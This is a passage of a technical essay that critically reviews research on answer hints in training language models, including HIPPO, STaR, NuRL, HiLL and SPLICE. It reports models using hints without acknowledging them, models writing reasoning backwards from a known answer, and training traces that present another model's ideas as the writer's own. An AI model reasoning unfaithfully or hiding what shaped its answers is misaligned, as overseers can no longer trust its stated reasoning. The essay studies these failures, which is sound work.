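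Suppose the model gives "9 pens" a 5% probability with no note and its ordinary trace. Adding the note but keeping that trace raises the probability to 15%, a direct effect of 10 percentage points. Leaving out the note but inserting the trace with the slip raises it from 5% to 85%, an indirect effect of 80 points. Most of the note's influence would then pass through a trace that never mentions it.

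Zaman and Srivastava ran this on three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using traces that did not acknowledge the hint. With professor hints, the indirect effect was above zero for every model and question set, and often about as large as the direct effect. When the metadata contained the answer, the direct effect was usually larger than the indirect effect. The indirect effect was usually the larger one when the model saw worked examples with black squares marking the right option, and then a question with black squares marking the hinted option. They suggest that metadata encourages the model to justify the answer afterwards because it reveals the answer outright.

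However, a positive indirect effect does not rule out rationalisation. Suppose a model chooses Thayer-Martin agar because of the professor's hint and only then writes a persuasive case for a *Neisseria* infection. If we show that case to the model without the hint, it will probably consider Thayer-Martin more likely, so the indirect effect would be large even though the answer came first. The effect is evidence that the trace can change an answer, but not that it did so when the model wrote it.

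We also need to test the hint without the trace, which Zaman and Srivastava did separately by replacing the whole trace with three dots. The answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% for one model with black squares. Those traces mattered, but in most of the other cases the hint alone was enough to produce the same answer.

Their other argument is that a model may omit the hint for brevity and mention it when given more attempts. In 16 attempts, Gemma-3-4B mentioned the professor at least once nearly 90% of the time. But a model with only a 13% chance of mentioning the professor in each independent attempt would have an 89% chance of doing so at least once in 16. The 16-attempt result is therefore weak evidence about the single trace that a reader normally sees.

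Zaman and Srivastava's judge was also poor at detecting mentions of the hint. It flagged only 31% of the traces that mentioned the hint, and only 36% of the traces it flagged actually mentioned it. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the dots test on traces that contained none of the hint's words and reached the same conclusions.

### Is an answer hint a good stand-in for a memorised answer?

HIPPO depends on the assumption that a model with the answer in its prompt reasons like a model that remembers the answer. Lin and colleagues cite *Unspoken Hints* and Young to support this assumption. Both found that models use hints without mentioning them. However, neither graded the reasoning, and Young tested only wrong answers.

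HIPPO's hint also differs from most hints in these tests because it appears in the model's own response, as if the model had already answered. The most similar hint in the tests presents an option as the model's earlier choice, and models acknowledge that kind least. But HIPPO prompts the model to answer before explaining, so the model has nothing to disclose, and rates of acknowledgement are little evidence of how it reasons.

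There is still a reasonable case for using hints in place of memorised answers. In both situations the model has the answer before it starts reasoning, so it can argue backwards. Both also lowered the quality of the reasoning. Gemini 3.1 Pro rated MedQA responses worse after reinforcement learning on memorised questions, and rated hinted responses worse still. Hints are also more practical, because a trainer can add a hint to any question but cannot switch a memory on and off.

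Lin and colleagues also examine which errors occur together by reporting a measure of agreement between each pair of four checks. Gemini checked whether the final answer was right (accuracy), whether the facts were true (knowledge), whether each step followed (logic), and whether claims had support (assertion).

| Pair of checks | Hinted traces | Standard reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and knowledge | 0.67 | 0.55 |
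| Accuracy and logic | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Accuracy and assertion | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Knowledge and logic | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Knowledge and assertion | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Logic and assertion | 0.84 | 0.84 |

Lin and colleagues call the values for hinted traces significantly higher and conclude that hints make errors occur together, so that a judge who notices a few can recognise a bad trace. But the average difference is under 0.05, there is none for logic or assertion, and only accuracy and knowledge differ by more than 0.1. They give no sample size, so it is hard to tell which differences are more than noise. They also describe the numbers in their caption as average quality scores, which would be a different measure.

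Two checks can also agree more often because errors become more common, even if the errors are no more correlated. If 40% of traces pass each of two unrelated checks, the checks agree on 52% of traces (both pass on 16% and both fail on 36%). If only 20% pass each check, the checks agree on 68%.

The rows with accuracy are especially puzzling. HIPPO supplies the right answer, so nearly every hinted trace should pass on accuracy, and the agreement between accuracy and knowledge should equal the share of traces with true facts, 67%. If the other sample also contains only right answers, 55% of its traces have true facts, and the hinted traces would have the better facts. Lin and colleagues may have measured something else, but the table is weak evidence either way. At most, the similar numbers suggest that the two kinds of trace have similar faults. A model with no memory of the questions might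 also produce these faults through ordinary bad reasoning.

We can't assume that a visible hint works like a memory stored in the model's weights, mainly because visible hints differ so much in their own effects. A professor's suggestion, a metadata tag and a black square can all point to the same option, but models acknowledge them at different rates, and the balance of direct and indirect effects also differs.

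The model may treat a hint as an instruction, and HIPPO's prompt explicitly tells it to answer first. A memorised answer comes without an instruction, and the memory may also be weak, so that the model leans towards Regan-Lowe medium but switches to another answer when the diagnosis doesn't fit. The model has little room to switch when its response already begins with the answer.

A model can also remember intermediate steps, which Lin and colleagues include in their definition of the shortcut, but their hint contains only the final answer. A model that remembers half a solution might write a sound first half and invent the rest. HIPPO also mixes the two conditions it treats as equivalent, seeing the answer in a hint and remembering it, because the model that writes the hinted traces has already trained on the answers.

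### How to compare hints with memories directly

A direct comparison would need newly written questions that the model cannot have seen. Researchers could fine-tune one copy of the model on the answers to half of the questions and another copy on the answers to the rest, so that each question is familiar to only one copy. For each question, they would then collect ordinary traces from both copies and a hinted trace from the copy that had not seen the answer.

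Some of the planted answers should be wrong. If a copy gives a wrong answer it saw in fine-tuning, and the other copy doesn't, the answer almost certainly came from memory. Researchers could then compare that copy's reasoning traces with traces that follow a wrong hint to the same answer. A judge who doesn't know which is which could mark the errors in both.

The mediation test would also work here. Researchers would measure the indirect effect of a memory by inserting the trace from the copy that remembers the answer into the other copy's response and seeing how far the probability of the planted answer rises. They could also train a classifier to distinguish hinted traces from ordinary ones and check whether it flags memory-based traces. If hints are a good substitute for memories, the two should produce similar errors and effects, and the classifier should work on both.

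The researchers should also vary how often the model is trained on each problem, from once to many times, and how much it is shown, from bare answers to full worked solutions. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned mostly on bare answers, which probably produces the kind of memory that an answer hint imitates best. Hints might imitate that memory well and still be a poor substitute for what a model retains from a competition problem that appeared with its solution in web training data.

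## Which hints help a model learn to reason?

HIPPO uses reasoning written from a known answer as a bad example. Four years earlier, *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) trained a model to imitate this kind of reasoning.

### Showing the answer, then hiding it

STaR, short for Self-Taught Reasoner, starts with questions that have known answers and about ten worked examples. The model attempts every question, and the trainer keeps the reasoning that led to right answers. For each question the model got wrong, the trainer shows it the answer and asks for reasoning that leads there. If the model reaches that answer, the trainer keeps this reasoning too, but removes the hint from the prompt, as if the model had solved the question unaided. The trainer fine-tunes a fresh copy of the original model on everything kept so far, then repeats the process. Zelikman and colleagues used "rationalization"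 as a neutral name for the hinted step.

STaR gives the model hints because a model that trains only on its own successes stops improving once it can solve no new questions. Hints raised the accuracy of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, from 68.8% to 72.5% on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. On the school word problems of GSM8K, accuracy rose only from 10.1% to 10.7%. Hinted reasoning covered 8.5% of the training questions for CommonsenseQA but only 0.5% for GSM8K, which may explain some of the difference.

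The trainer checks only the final answer, and a hint makes that check much worse at filtering out bad reasoning. Suppose a model answering five-option questions reasons soundly in half of its attempts and always gets those right. In the other half it reasons badly and is right one time in five. Out of 100 attempts without hints, the trainer keeps 50 sound ones and 10 bad ones, so 83% of the training text is sound. If the model can see the answer, nearly all 100 attempts end on the right option, and only about half of the training text is sound. In practice the share is probably lower, because the trainer gives hints only on questions the model has just failed.

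In theory, a hint need not lead to bad reasoning. If x is the question, r the reasoning and y the answer, the rules of probability give

p(r | x, y) = p(r | x) · p(y | x, r) / p(y | x)

A model that followed this rule would favour reasoning that leads to the answer and that it could have written unaided. But a model with the answer in its prompt can write any reasoning at all and then add the answer. In TRICE, a training method from 2023, the guide model pasted in the answer at the end.

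Zelikman and colleagues found a similar fault. One question asked where Billy might have been while he waited for his wife to arrive from France. The model argued that people wait for flights at an airport, then chose the hinted option, "train station". In these experiments, they left some hints visible during training so that the model would not forget how to use them. It seems to have learned that the hinted option is always right.

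Hiding the hint avoids that lesson but brings a different risk. The model learns to produce, from the question alone, an argument that it could write only because it already knew the conclusion. This is useful practice if the argument is good, but the model learns to rationalise if the argument is a rationalisation.

There is little evidence on how often each of these happened. Crowdworkers preferred STaR's reasoning to the untrained model's, but the STaR samples came from a version trained without the hinted step. The obvious alternative to hints is to sample more varied attempts until one succeeds, but this was no safer. It produced more right answers with wrong reasoning, and in arithmetic the written working became nonsense. Recent work such as *SkillFactory* (2025) still uses hidden answer hints.

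### Hints for questions that every rollout fails

GRPO has the same difficulty as STaR without hints, since a group of rollouts that all fail gives it nothing to learn from. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning*, give the probability that a group of G rollouts contains both right and wrong answers:

s(p) = 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

If each rollout has a 1% chance of being right, a group of eight is useful only about 8% of the time. A hint that raises that chance to 50% makes the group useful 99% of the time.

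Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025) built a method called NuRL, described in *Nudging the Boundaries of LLM Reasoning*. Before training, they give the model each question with its answer and ask it to explain why the answer is right. They then ask it to turn the explanation into a short hint about the core concept, with no steps, calculations or final answer. During training, the model first attempts each question several times without help. If every attempt fails, it tries again with the hint added to the question in all attempts but one.

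The unhinted rollout makes it less likely that the whole second group succeeds, which would also give no signal. If seven hinted rollouts succeed and the unhinted one fails, the GRPO formula gives each success an advantage of about +0.38 and the failure about −2.65. The strongest push from any single rollout is then away from the unaided attempt, and the model still has to learn a better approach from the hinted ones.

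Averaged over six tests without hints, NuRL beat ordinary GRPO by 1.62 points on a Llama model, 1.75 on a model derived from Llama, and 0.79 on a Qwen model. When a stronger model, o4-mini, wrote the hints, the gain on the Llama model rose to 3.44 points.

These gains depend on when the trainer gives the hints. The table compares schedules on the Llama model, with ordinary GRPO in the first row.

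| Use of abstract hints | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| None (GRPO) | 56.92% | 27.98% |
| From the start, on every question | 53.41% | 24.84% |
| From the start, only if all rollouts fail | 56.06% | 27.63% |
| After GRPO stops improving, on every question | 53.09% | 26.62% |
| After GRPO stops improving, only if all rollouts fail | 58.04% | 28.28% |

Only the last schedule beat training without hints, and its advantage on GPQA was little more than half a question out of 198. Hinting on every question clearly hurt performance, even though the hints were abstract.

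Chen and colleagues also argue that NuRL extends what a model can solve, because it raised the share of GPQA questions that the model got right at least once in 1,024 attempts from 63.6% to 69.7%. This isn't good evidence of new reasoning ability, because GPQA is multiple choice, and a model that picked the right option 1% of the time would almost certainly pick it at least once in 1,024 attempts. The increase may only mean that the model varies its answers more.

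### How much should a hint reveal?

NuRL's developers compared four kinds of help and illustrated them with a question about coloured balls at a school football match. The 72 players in one team each receive four yellow balls, two other teams receive balls of other colours, and the model must find what percentage of all the balls are yellow.

The abstract hint gives only the method, which is to count the yellow balls, divide by the total across all teams and multiply by 100. Partial steps give the first quarter of a solution, here the calculation 72 × 4 = 288. An explanation goes through the whole calculation, dividing 288 by 2,007 to get 14.35%. The last kind gives the answer, with a warning not to accept it blindly.

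Models trained with abstract hints were the most accurate when tested without hints, followed by those trained with partial steps, explanations and finally bare answers. Despite the warning, the model learned to output the given answer for the reward, which doesn't help when there is no hint. Explanations often gave the answer away too, with remarks that the known answer was different and the model should try another method.

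Chen and colleagues conclude that the more a hint reveals, the less the model learns. The ranking fits that conclusion, but the four conditions also differ in how the training text was written. For the explanations, the trainer replaced failed rollouts with text written from the answer. In the other conditions, the model wrote its own response after reading some help. Explanations may therefore have done badly because the model was training on text it would not have written itself.

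An abstract hint can also reveal more than it seems to. One of NuRL's self-generated hints is for a question about the most heat that can be supplied during the electrolysis of water, with options of 237, 286, 163 and 49 kJ. The hint is to take the difference between the energy needed to break up water and the useful energy available. Both values, 286 and 237 kJ, are among the options, so the model only has to subtract them to get 49 kJ.

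Wang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Tell the Answer, Truly Guide the Reasoning During RL Rollouts*, also favour general strategic advice, which they call Meta-Hints. Their method, HINT, gives this advice when all rollouts on a question fail. They compare it with LUFFY, which mixes complete solutions from elsewhere into training, and BREAD, which gives the model just enough of a solution to succeed some of the time. The table shows average accuracy on four sets of mathematics problems.

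| Training method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 39.9% | 29.0% | 10.6% |
| LUFFY (complete solutions) | 40.8% | 30.0% | 11.9% |
| BREAD (partial solutions) | 39.9% | 30.4% | 11.8% |
| GRPO with Meta-Hints | 42.1% | 32.2% | 12.1% |
| HINT | 42.9% | 33.8% | 12.8% |

Abstract advice scores highest on all three models, though on Llama it beats complete solutions by only 0.2 points before the other part of HINT is added. LUFFY and BREAD are also separate training methods, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of abstraction.

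When the model trained with partial solutions, its reward rose quickly but its accuracy on MATH-500 did not improve. It was getting better at finishing solutions that someone else had started, but this didn't help it start its own. Abstract hints helped most on the hardest MATH-500 problems, where HINT reached 66.4% and both GRPO and BREAD reached 58.2%. On the easiest problems, BREAD was slightly ahead.

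### Training with the hint and testing without it

All these methods remove the hint at test time, so what the model learns with the hint has to carry over to working without it. The trainer can either leave the hint in the prompt when updating the model or, as STaR does, pair the response with the original question. Leaving the hint in reinforces the response in the setting where the model wrote it, but the improvement may then depend on the hint. Using the original question trains the model to work without the hint, but on text that it might hardly ever write in that setting.

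HINT takes the second way. Wang and colleagues found that training on complete or partial solutions often runs into the limits GRPO sets on how far an update may change a token's probability, and much of the signal is lost. They measure this with a score called Affinity:

Affinity = EUR · exp(−UC / τ)

EUR is the share of the update that stays within a set limit, with each token weighted by the size of its advantage. UC is how unevenly the probabilities within that limit change, and τ is a constant. HINT gives less weight to hinted groups with low Affinity, which explains the change from the fourth row of the table to the fifth. Affinity measures how smoothly the model absorbs a text, so a fluent rationalisation could score well.

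In *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (October 2026), Phan, Hegde and colleagues also train on the original question. They cut a reference solution into pieces and show the model some of them. If every attempt at a question fails, they reveal one more piece in the next round, and if at least one succeeds, they reveal one fewer. By their formula, with eight attempts per question, the help tends to shrink once each attempt has more than about an 8% chance of success.

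They keep a hinted response only if it earns a higher reward than every unaided attempt in the same round, and then train the model to reproduce it without the hint. With a right-or-wrong reward, they keep a correct hinted response only when every unaided attempt was wrong. This is very close to STaR's hinted step, except that the help is gradual. On the hardest questions the model may still see the entire solution, and then checking the final answer is as weak a filter as it was in STaR.

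### Measuring how much a solution relies on the hint

Xia and colleagues leave the hint in the prompt during updates, and try to choose hints whose benefit lasts after the hints are removed. Their method, HiLL, trains a second model to write the hints. This model reads the question, one failed attempt and a reference solution, then proposes four hints. The model that is learning to reason attempts the question eight times with each hint.

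For a response t to question q with hint h, the hint reliance is

ρ = log p(t | q, h) − log p(t | q)

It is near zero if the model would be about as likely to write the response without the hint, and large if the response is plausible only with it. HiLL divides ρ by the number of tokens in the response and averages over the correct responses. The hint then earns the reward

R = s(p_h) · exp(−max(ρ, 0) / T)

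Here p_h is the share of hinted attempts that succeed, s is the mixed-group probability defined above, and T is a constant set to 0.3. The first factor favours hints that produce both successes and failures, and the second favours low reliance.

For example, one question asks for the curve traced by the intersection of two moving lines. With a short hint to write the intersection in terms of a parameter and then eliminate the parameter, one attempt in eight succeeded. With a 108-word hint that set up the coordinates and equations, three in eight succeeded. The value of s is 0.66 for the short hint and 0.98 for the long one. If the reliance per token is 0.03 for the short hint and 0.3 for the long one, the second factor is 0.90 and 0.37 respectively. The short hint then has the higher reward, about 0.59 against 0.36, even though it led to fewer right answers.

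The two hints come from models trained with and without the reliance penalty. On average, the penalty made hints shorter and less mathematical. It also raised accuracy on six sets of mathematics problems from 23.7% to 24.6% for a Llama model and from 42.7% to 44.2% for a Qwen model. Ordinary GRPO reached 21.9% and 41.1%, respectively. However, each training step takes about 3.8 times as long as with GRPO on Llama and 2.6 times as long on Qwen.

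Xia and colleagues support the penalty with a proof that the chance of success without the hint is at least p_h · exp(−ρ), where p_h is the chance of success with the hint and ρ is the average total reliance on the hint in a correct response, not divided by length. If half of the hinted attempts succeed and ρ is 3, the model must already succeed without the hint at least 2.5% of the time. But a response of 1,000 tokens with a reliance of 0.03 per token has a total of 30, which lowers the guaranteed chance to less than one in a trillion. The bound also applies only to the current model and doesn't predict how much training will improve it. The accuracy results are therefore a better argument for the penalty than the proof.

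Low reliance doesn't guarantee a good hint either. Another question gives the four sides of a trapezoid and asks for its shorter diagonal. HiLL's hint mentions a triangle with sides 14, 12 and 10 and a result "just above 25". The diagonal is exactly 25, so a hint that was meant to be conceptual nearly reveals the answer, and the value it suggests is slightly too high.

Hint reliance would detect some rationalisations and miss others. An argument that makes sense only to someone who knows the answer should be much less probable without the hint, so its hint reliance would be high. But if the model has memorised the answer, it may write the same rationalisation with or without the hint, and the reliance would be close to zero.

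### Do higher scores mean better reasoning?

Testing a model without hints shows whether it has learned more than to copy them, but not whether its reasoning is sounder. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their models may still make things up, because NuRL checks only final answers. Wang and colleagues claim that Meta-Hints encourage genuine reasoning rather than memorisation, but their evidence is accuracy.

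NuRL, HINT and HiLL also differ from HIPPO in when they intervene. They give hints only when every rollout on a question fails. A model that has memorised the answer will usually get at least one rollout right, so it receives no hint and GRPO keeps rewarding the recalled answer. Hints given this way may help a model learn to derive answers it could not reach before, but they do not directly discourage it from recalling memorised ones.

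The NuRL paper includes one pair of responses that show the models' reasoning, on the problem of evaluating √(9 + 8 cos 20°) − sec 20°. The model trained with plain GRPO wrote that it had omitted the simplification "for brevity" and gave the wrong answer, 2. The model trained with NuRL calculated a value of about 2.9998, guessed 3, and then proved it with the formula for the cosine of a triple angle. Here the answer came before the argument, but the response made this clear and the proof is valid. A single example chosen by the developers can't establish a trend.

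*Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (Mahdavi, Farhadi and colleagues, 2026) offers broader evidence because it tests models on proofs as well as final answers. Its method, SPLICE, also from October, uses hints to prepare training data and involves no reinforcement learning. A reasoning model with 30 billion parameters writes a solution, and a tutor model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, compares it with a reference. If the solution fails, the tutor cuts the trace back to its last useful paragraph and inserts a hint, and the reasoning model continues from there. The hints range from naming the next goal to carrying out the step where the model is stuck, and they get stronger only while the model makes no progress.

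The tutor accepted traces for 2,130 of 2,500 competition problems, and 1,362 of those traces contained at least one hint. Mahdavi and colleagues removed 121 traces with obvious defects and fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on the rest. The model scored 64.4% on AIME and averaged 1.15 out of 7 on olympiad proofs, compared with 60.6% and 0.97 for the same model trained on 2,500 unedited traces. Training only on the 768 traces that needed no hint gave 59.9% and 1.04, though some of that shortfall may come from having fewer examples.

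A proof score is better evidence of sound reasoning than a matching number, because the grader has to follow the argument. But 1.15 out of 7 is low, and the graders read only the final write-up, not the trace before it. The trace also misrepresents where some of its ideas came from. The tutor rewrites each hint in the reasoning model's own style, and for the next 200 tokens the software blocks words such as "Wait" and "But", which the model tended to use to dismiss the hints. The smaller model therefore learns from traces that present another model's ideas as the writer's own. This may well teach it better mathematics, but it is a poor way to teach it to be honest about where its ideas come from.

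## How does comparison with hinted traces penalise rationalisation?

Unlike NuRL, HINT and HiLL, HIPPO works on correct rollouts. For each one, a judge model compares the reasoning with traces that the model being trained wrote after seeing the answer. The rollout earns a small bonus if it wins more than half of these comparisons.

Lin and colleagues derive the bonus from the more general goal of keeping the model's behaviour far from that of a model that takes shortcuts. The derivation helps distinguish the parts of HIPPO that have a mathematical justification from those that depend on the judge.

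### From a distance to a win rate

Researchers call a model a policy when they treat it as a source of actions, in this case responses. For each question, a policy gives every possible trace some probability. Let p be the policy in training, and let q be a shortcut policy, an imaginary model that recalls the answer and writes reasoning to fit it. Lin and colleagues start from the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two:

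KL(p ‖ q) = average of log [p(z) / q(z)] over traces z written by p

The divergence is zero if the policies are identical, and it grows as p writes traces that q would rarely write. Training a model to maximise the divergence directly would probably go badly. The log ratio for a trace is a sum over its tokens, so it gets noisier as traces get longer. The divergence also has no upper limit, so the model could keep raising it by writing strange text that no shortcut policy would produce.

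Lin and colleagues therefore turn to total variation (TV), the largest difference between the probabilities that p and q give to any set of traces. If p names the right bacterium in 90% of its traces and q does so in 50%, TV is at least 0.4. It can never exceed 1. Pinsker's inequality relates it to the divergence:

KL ≥ 2 · TV²

Nobody can check every possible set of traces to compute TV, but any rule that scores each trace between 0 and 1 gives a lower bound on it. The bound is the rule's average score under p minus its average score under q, and it equals TV for the best possible rule.

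HIPPO gets its scores from a judge that compares pairs. J(z, z′) is 1 if the judge prefers trace z and 0 if it prefers z′, and a tie naturally counts as ½. The score of a trace is its win rate against traces from q. Let w be the average win rate of traces from p. To find the gap between the policies, we also need the average win rate of q's traces against other traces from q. This is exactly ½ if swapping the two traces always reverses the verdict, because neither trace in such a pair has an advantage. The gap is therefore w − ½, and

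KL ≥ 2 · (w − ½)²

If ordinary traces win 80% of the time, the divergence is at least 0.18 nats (units based on natural logarithms). Even if they always win, the lower bound is only 0.5 nats.

Lin and colleagues present |w − ½| as the lower bound on the divergence. This quantity rises and falls with the correct bound, but it can be larger than the divergence. Suppose there are only two possible traces, one sound and one unsound. The ordinary policy writes the sound one 80% of the time and the shortcut policy 60% of the time. The judge always prefers the sound trace and declares a tie when both are the same. The ordinary policy then wins outright in 32% of comparisons and ties in 56%, so w is 0.6 and |w − ½| is 0.1. The divergence is about 0.092 nats, which is less than 0.1 but above the correct bound of 0.02.

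This error does no harm in training, because raising w raises both quantities as long as w is above ½. The absolute value matters more, because it makes a policy whose traces lose 90% of the time count as equally far from the shortcut policy as one whose traces win 90% of the time. Lin and colleagues drop the absolute value because ordinary traces usually win in their data. HIPPO then rewards the model for winning comparisons rather than for differing from the shortcut policy.

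### Why distance is not enough

The lower bound on the divergence never exceeds 0.5 nats, which is very weak for long texts. If two policies differ by an average of 0.03 nats per token, their divergence over a 500-token trace is 15 nats. Raising w from 0.6 to 0.9 lifts the bound from 0.02 to 0.32 nats, but the true divergence could stay at 15 or even fall. So the derivation doesn't prove that HIPPO moves the model away from shortcuts.

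Part of the weakness comes from the inequalities Lin and colleagues chose. *When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm* (2026), a study of attacks spread across several AI agents, gives a tighter bound on the chance that a detector ranks a random attack above a random harmless case.

 The same relation holds for HIPPO's win rate:

w ≤ ½ + TV − TV² / 2

When w is 0.8, TV must be at least 0.37, compared with 0.30 from the simpler argument. If ordinary traces always win, TV must be 1, so the two policies never write the same trace and the divergence is infinite. The ceiling of 0.5 nats therefore comes from the proof, not the method. But a win rate near ½ may mean either that the model is rationalising or that the judge cannot tell the difference.

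A larger problem is that a model can be far from the shortcut policy without reasoning well. It could write in another language or make up a different wrong diagnosis every time. HIPPO discourages this only because the judge has instructions to prefer rigorous reasoning.

Hinted traces can also differ from ordinary ones in ways that have little to do with soundness. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a model fine-tuned on traces written with the answer in view tended to state the answer earlier in its reasoning, even on new problems with no answer shown. HIPPO avoids teaching this habit directly because it uses such traces for comparison instead of training the model to imitate them. But a judge could rely mostly on which trace states the answer first, and a model could then win the comparison by stating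 its answer later.

### The training procedure

For each question, the model writes eight ordinary rollouts and eight hinted traces, which begin with the correct answer.

Only rollouts with correct answers are compared with hinted traces. For each one, a judge model with 4 billion parameters reads the question, the rollout's trace and one of the hinted traces. The prompt labels the two traces only as A and B. It mentions five criteria but lists only four: coherent logic, supported claims, valid knowledge, and depth with clarity. Under supported claims, the judge should penalise numbers that appear without explanation and reasoning that works backwards from a target answer. The judge can choose either trace or call them equal.

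Language models often favour a trace because of its position in the prompt. Lin and colleagues therefore run each comparison in both orders and combine the verdicts:

J̃(a, b) = ½ · [J(a, b) + 1 − J(b, a)]

If the judge picks whichever trace comes first, J(a, b) and J(b, a) are both 1 and the combined score is ½, the same as a tie. If it picks trace a in both orders, the score is 1. Combining the two orders restores the symmetry that the derivation requires, but it doubles the number of verdicts. Each correct rollout requires 16 verdicts, so a question with eight correct rollouts requires 128. With 128 questions in a batch, one training step can require 16,384 verdicts.

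*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a solution that takes less compute. Beam's developers compared each response with an anchor response and kept the same order for every comparison on a given prompt. A bias towards the first position then adds roughly the same amount to every reward in the group, and GRPO removes that amount by subtracting the group's mean. This wouldn't work for HIPPO, which turns win rates into yes-or-no rewards. If position bias raised every win rate from 0.4 to 0.6, every correct rollout would receive the bonus.

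HIPPO averages a rollout's scores over the eight hinted traces. If the average is above 0.5, the comparison reward is 1, and otherwise it is 0. The total reward is

R = 1.0 · correct + 1.0 · well formatted + 0.25 · preferred

A well-formatted rollout therefore earns 1 if its answer is wrong, 2 if it is right, and 2.25 if it is right and the judge prefers the reasoning. A wrong answer gets no bonus, however persuasive its reasoning. If the judge calls every pair equal, no rollout gets the bonus and HIPPO reduces to ordinary GRPO.

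### What the bonus does within a group

In an example group of eight well-formatted rollouts, six have the right answer, and the judge prefers three of those six to the hinted traces. The mean reward is 1.84 and the standard deviation is 0.50. The last column gives the advantages that GRPO would assign without the comparison.

| Rollouts | Reward | Advantage with HIPPO | Advantage without comparison |
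|---|---|---|---|
| 3 correct, preferred | 2.25 | +0.81 | +0.58 |
| 3 correct, not preferred | 2.00 | +0.31 | +0.58 |
| 2 wrong | 1.00 | −1.69 | −1.73 |

Training still makes the three correct but unconvincing traces more likely, though by less than before. If they are rationalisations, HIPPO reinforces rationalisation in this group, but less than it reinforces the better reasoning.

With these weights, a correct trace without the bonus gets a negative advantage only if preferred rollouts outnumber wrong ones by more than four to one. In a group of eight, that requires at least one preferred rollout if no answers are wrong and at least five if one is wrong, and it can't happen if two or more are wrong.

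This matters most on questions that the model cannot yet derive reliably. In the earlier example of two recalled answers and six attempts at derivation, ordinary GRPO gave derivation an average advantage of −0.33 and recall +1. Suppose HIPPO's judge is perfect, giving the bonus to both successful derivations and neither recalled answer. The averages become about −0.26 and +0.77, so the update still favours recall. It would favour derivation only if the comparison had a weight above 2, more than twice the reward for a correct answer.

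HIPPO has much more influence when all eight answers are correct and ordinary GRPO gives no signal. If the judge prefers four of the eight, those four get an advantage of +1 and the others get −1, the same as if four answers were right and four were wrong. The weight of 0.25 cancels out here because GRPO divides by the standard deviation.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, use recorded success rates on 215,608 Big-Math problems to estimate that 44% of groups of eight answers would be all right or all wrong, and so provide no signal. HIPPO can recover a signal only from groups in which every answer is right. These may be common in its training, because Lin and colleagues deliberately taught the model the answers, but they don't report how common.

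Bay and Yearick also discuss Dr. GRPO, a variant that subtracts the mean but does not divide by the standard deviation. Under Dr. GRPO, the all-correct group would have advantages of +0.125 and −0.125 instead of +1 and −1. HIPPO's strength in these groups thus comes largely from GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which is unrelated to hints.

That detail also amplifies mistakes. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), which studies recommendation systems, shows that a tiny difference in reward can produce the same advantages as the difference between success and failure. If the tiny difference is only noise, the model still gets a full-sized update. In HIPPO, if all eight rollouts in a group are correct but the judge prefers seven and wrongly rejects the eighth, the rejected one gets an advantage of −2.65. Ordinary GRPO would give it an advantage of zero, because all eight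 would have the same reward.

The threshold is also fairly easy to pass. Suppose an ordinary rollout is itself a rationalisation, and its quality is typical of the eight hinted traces. If the judge ranks all nine consistently and without ties, the rollout is equally likely to take any of the nine places. In four of those places it beats at least five hinted traces, so it has a 44% chance of earning the bonus. If all eight rollouts are rationalisations, training will favour the ones that the judge finds most convincing. Requiring a rollout to beat at least seven of the eight hinted traces would reduce the chance to 22%, but some sound reasoning would lose the bonus too.

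### Why compare with traces outside the group?

Unlike HIPPO, Pref-GRPO compares ordinary rollouts with one another. It is one of Lin and colleagues' baselines, and it rewards each rollout for its win rate within the group. Every win for one rollout is a loss for another, so the average win rate is always ½, however good the reasoning becomes.

Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* that a reward of this kind still affects GRPO training, even though no change in the model can raise the reward's average. For groups of eight, GRPO amplifies the reward by a factor of 8/7. They compare the result to a zero-sum tournament in which responses compete with each other.

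A model can still learn from such a tournament, because training favours the responses that win. But when all eight responses are sound, some must have lower win rates than others unless all are tied, and GRPO then discourages them. With hinted traces as opponents, all eight can win and receive the same reward, so GRPO discourages none of them. HIPPO's rewards also don't depend on the other ordinary rollouts, so subtracting the group's mean doesn't cause the distortion that Gao and colleagues describe.

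### Where the practice departs from the theory

Lin and colleagues justify the yes-or-no reward by noting that the best scoring rule for measuring total variation (TV) gives each trace either 0 or 1. But that rule gives 1 to traces that are more likely under p than under q, and these are not necessarily the traces with a win rate above 0.5.

Thresholding also means that the shortcut policy's average score is no longer fixed at ½. In the example with two possible traces, 60% of the shortcut policy's traces are sound. A sound trace has a win rate of 0.7 against that policy, and an unsound one 0.2. Thresholding changes these scores to 1 and 0, so the average score is 0.8 for the ordinary policy and 0.6 for the shortcut policy.

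The correct gap is 0.2, which here equals TV exactly. Subtracting ½ instead of 0.6 would give a gap of 0.3 and imply a minimum divergence of 0.18 nats, about twice the actual divergence of 0.092. Thresholding can therefore give a better measure of the distance, but only if one also measures the average score of the hinted traces, which HIPPO does not do.

HIPPO's hinted traces come from the model in training, given a different prompt, so they change whenever the model does. If they came from a fixed shortcut policy instead, the wrong baseline would hardly matter for training, since subtracting a constant doesn't change which rollouts do better than others.

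Using the same model to write both kinds of trace keeps general ability the same, so the judge is less likely to reward ordinary rollouts merely for better style. But the win rate can also rise because the model has become worse at explaining answers it already has, and it may not change if training improves both kinds of reasoning equally. Researchers could also measure the win rate against a set of hinted traces saved from the start of training.

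HIPPO also departs from the derivation by comparing only rollouts with correct answers, whereas the derivation averages over every trace the model writes. The average comparison reward is therefore the share of rollouts that are both correct and preferred. It can rise because the model gets more answers right, even if the quality of reasoning in its correct rollouts stays the same.

Excluding wrong answers is still sensible, since few trainers would want to reward a polished argument for a wrong answer. But the exclusion makes HIPPO a practical way to reward better-looking reasoning among correct answers, rather than a direct way to maximise the distance in the proof.

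### Does the threshold help?

Lin and colleagues tested the threshold by training versions of HIPPO on medical questions and measuring accuracy on the MedQA validation set.

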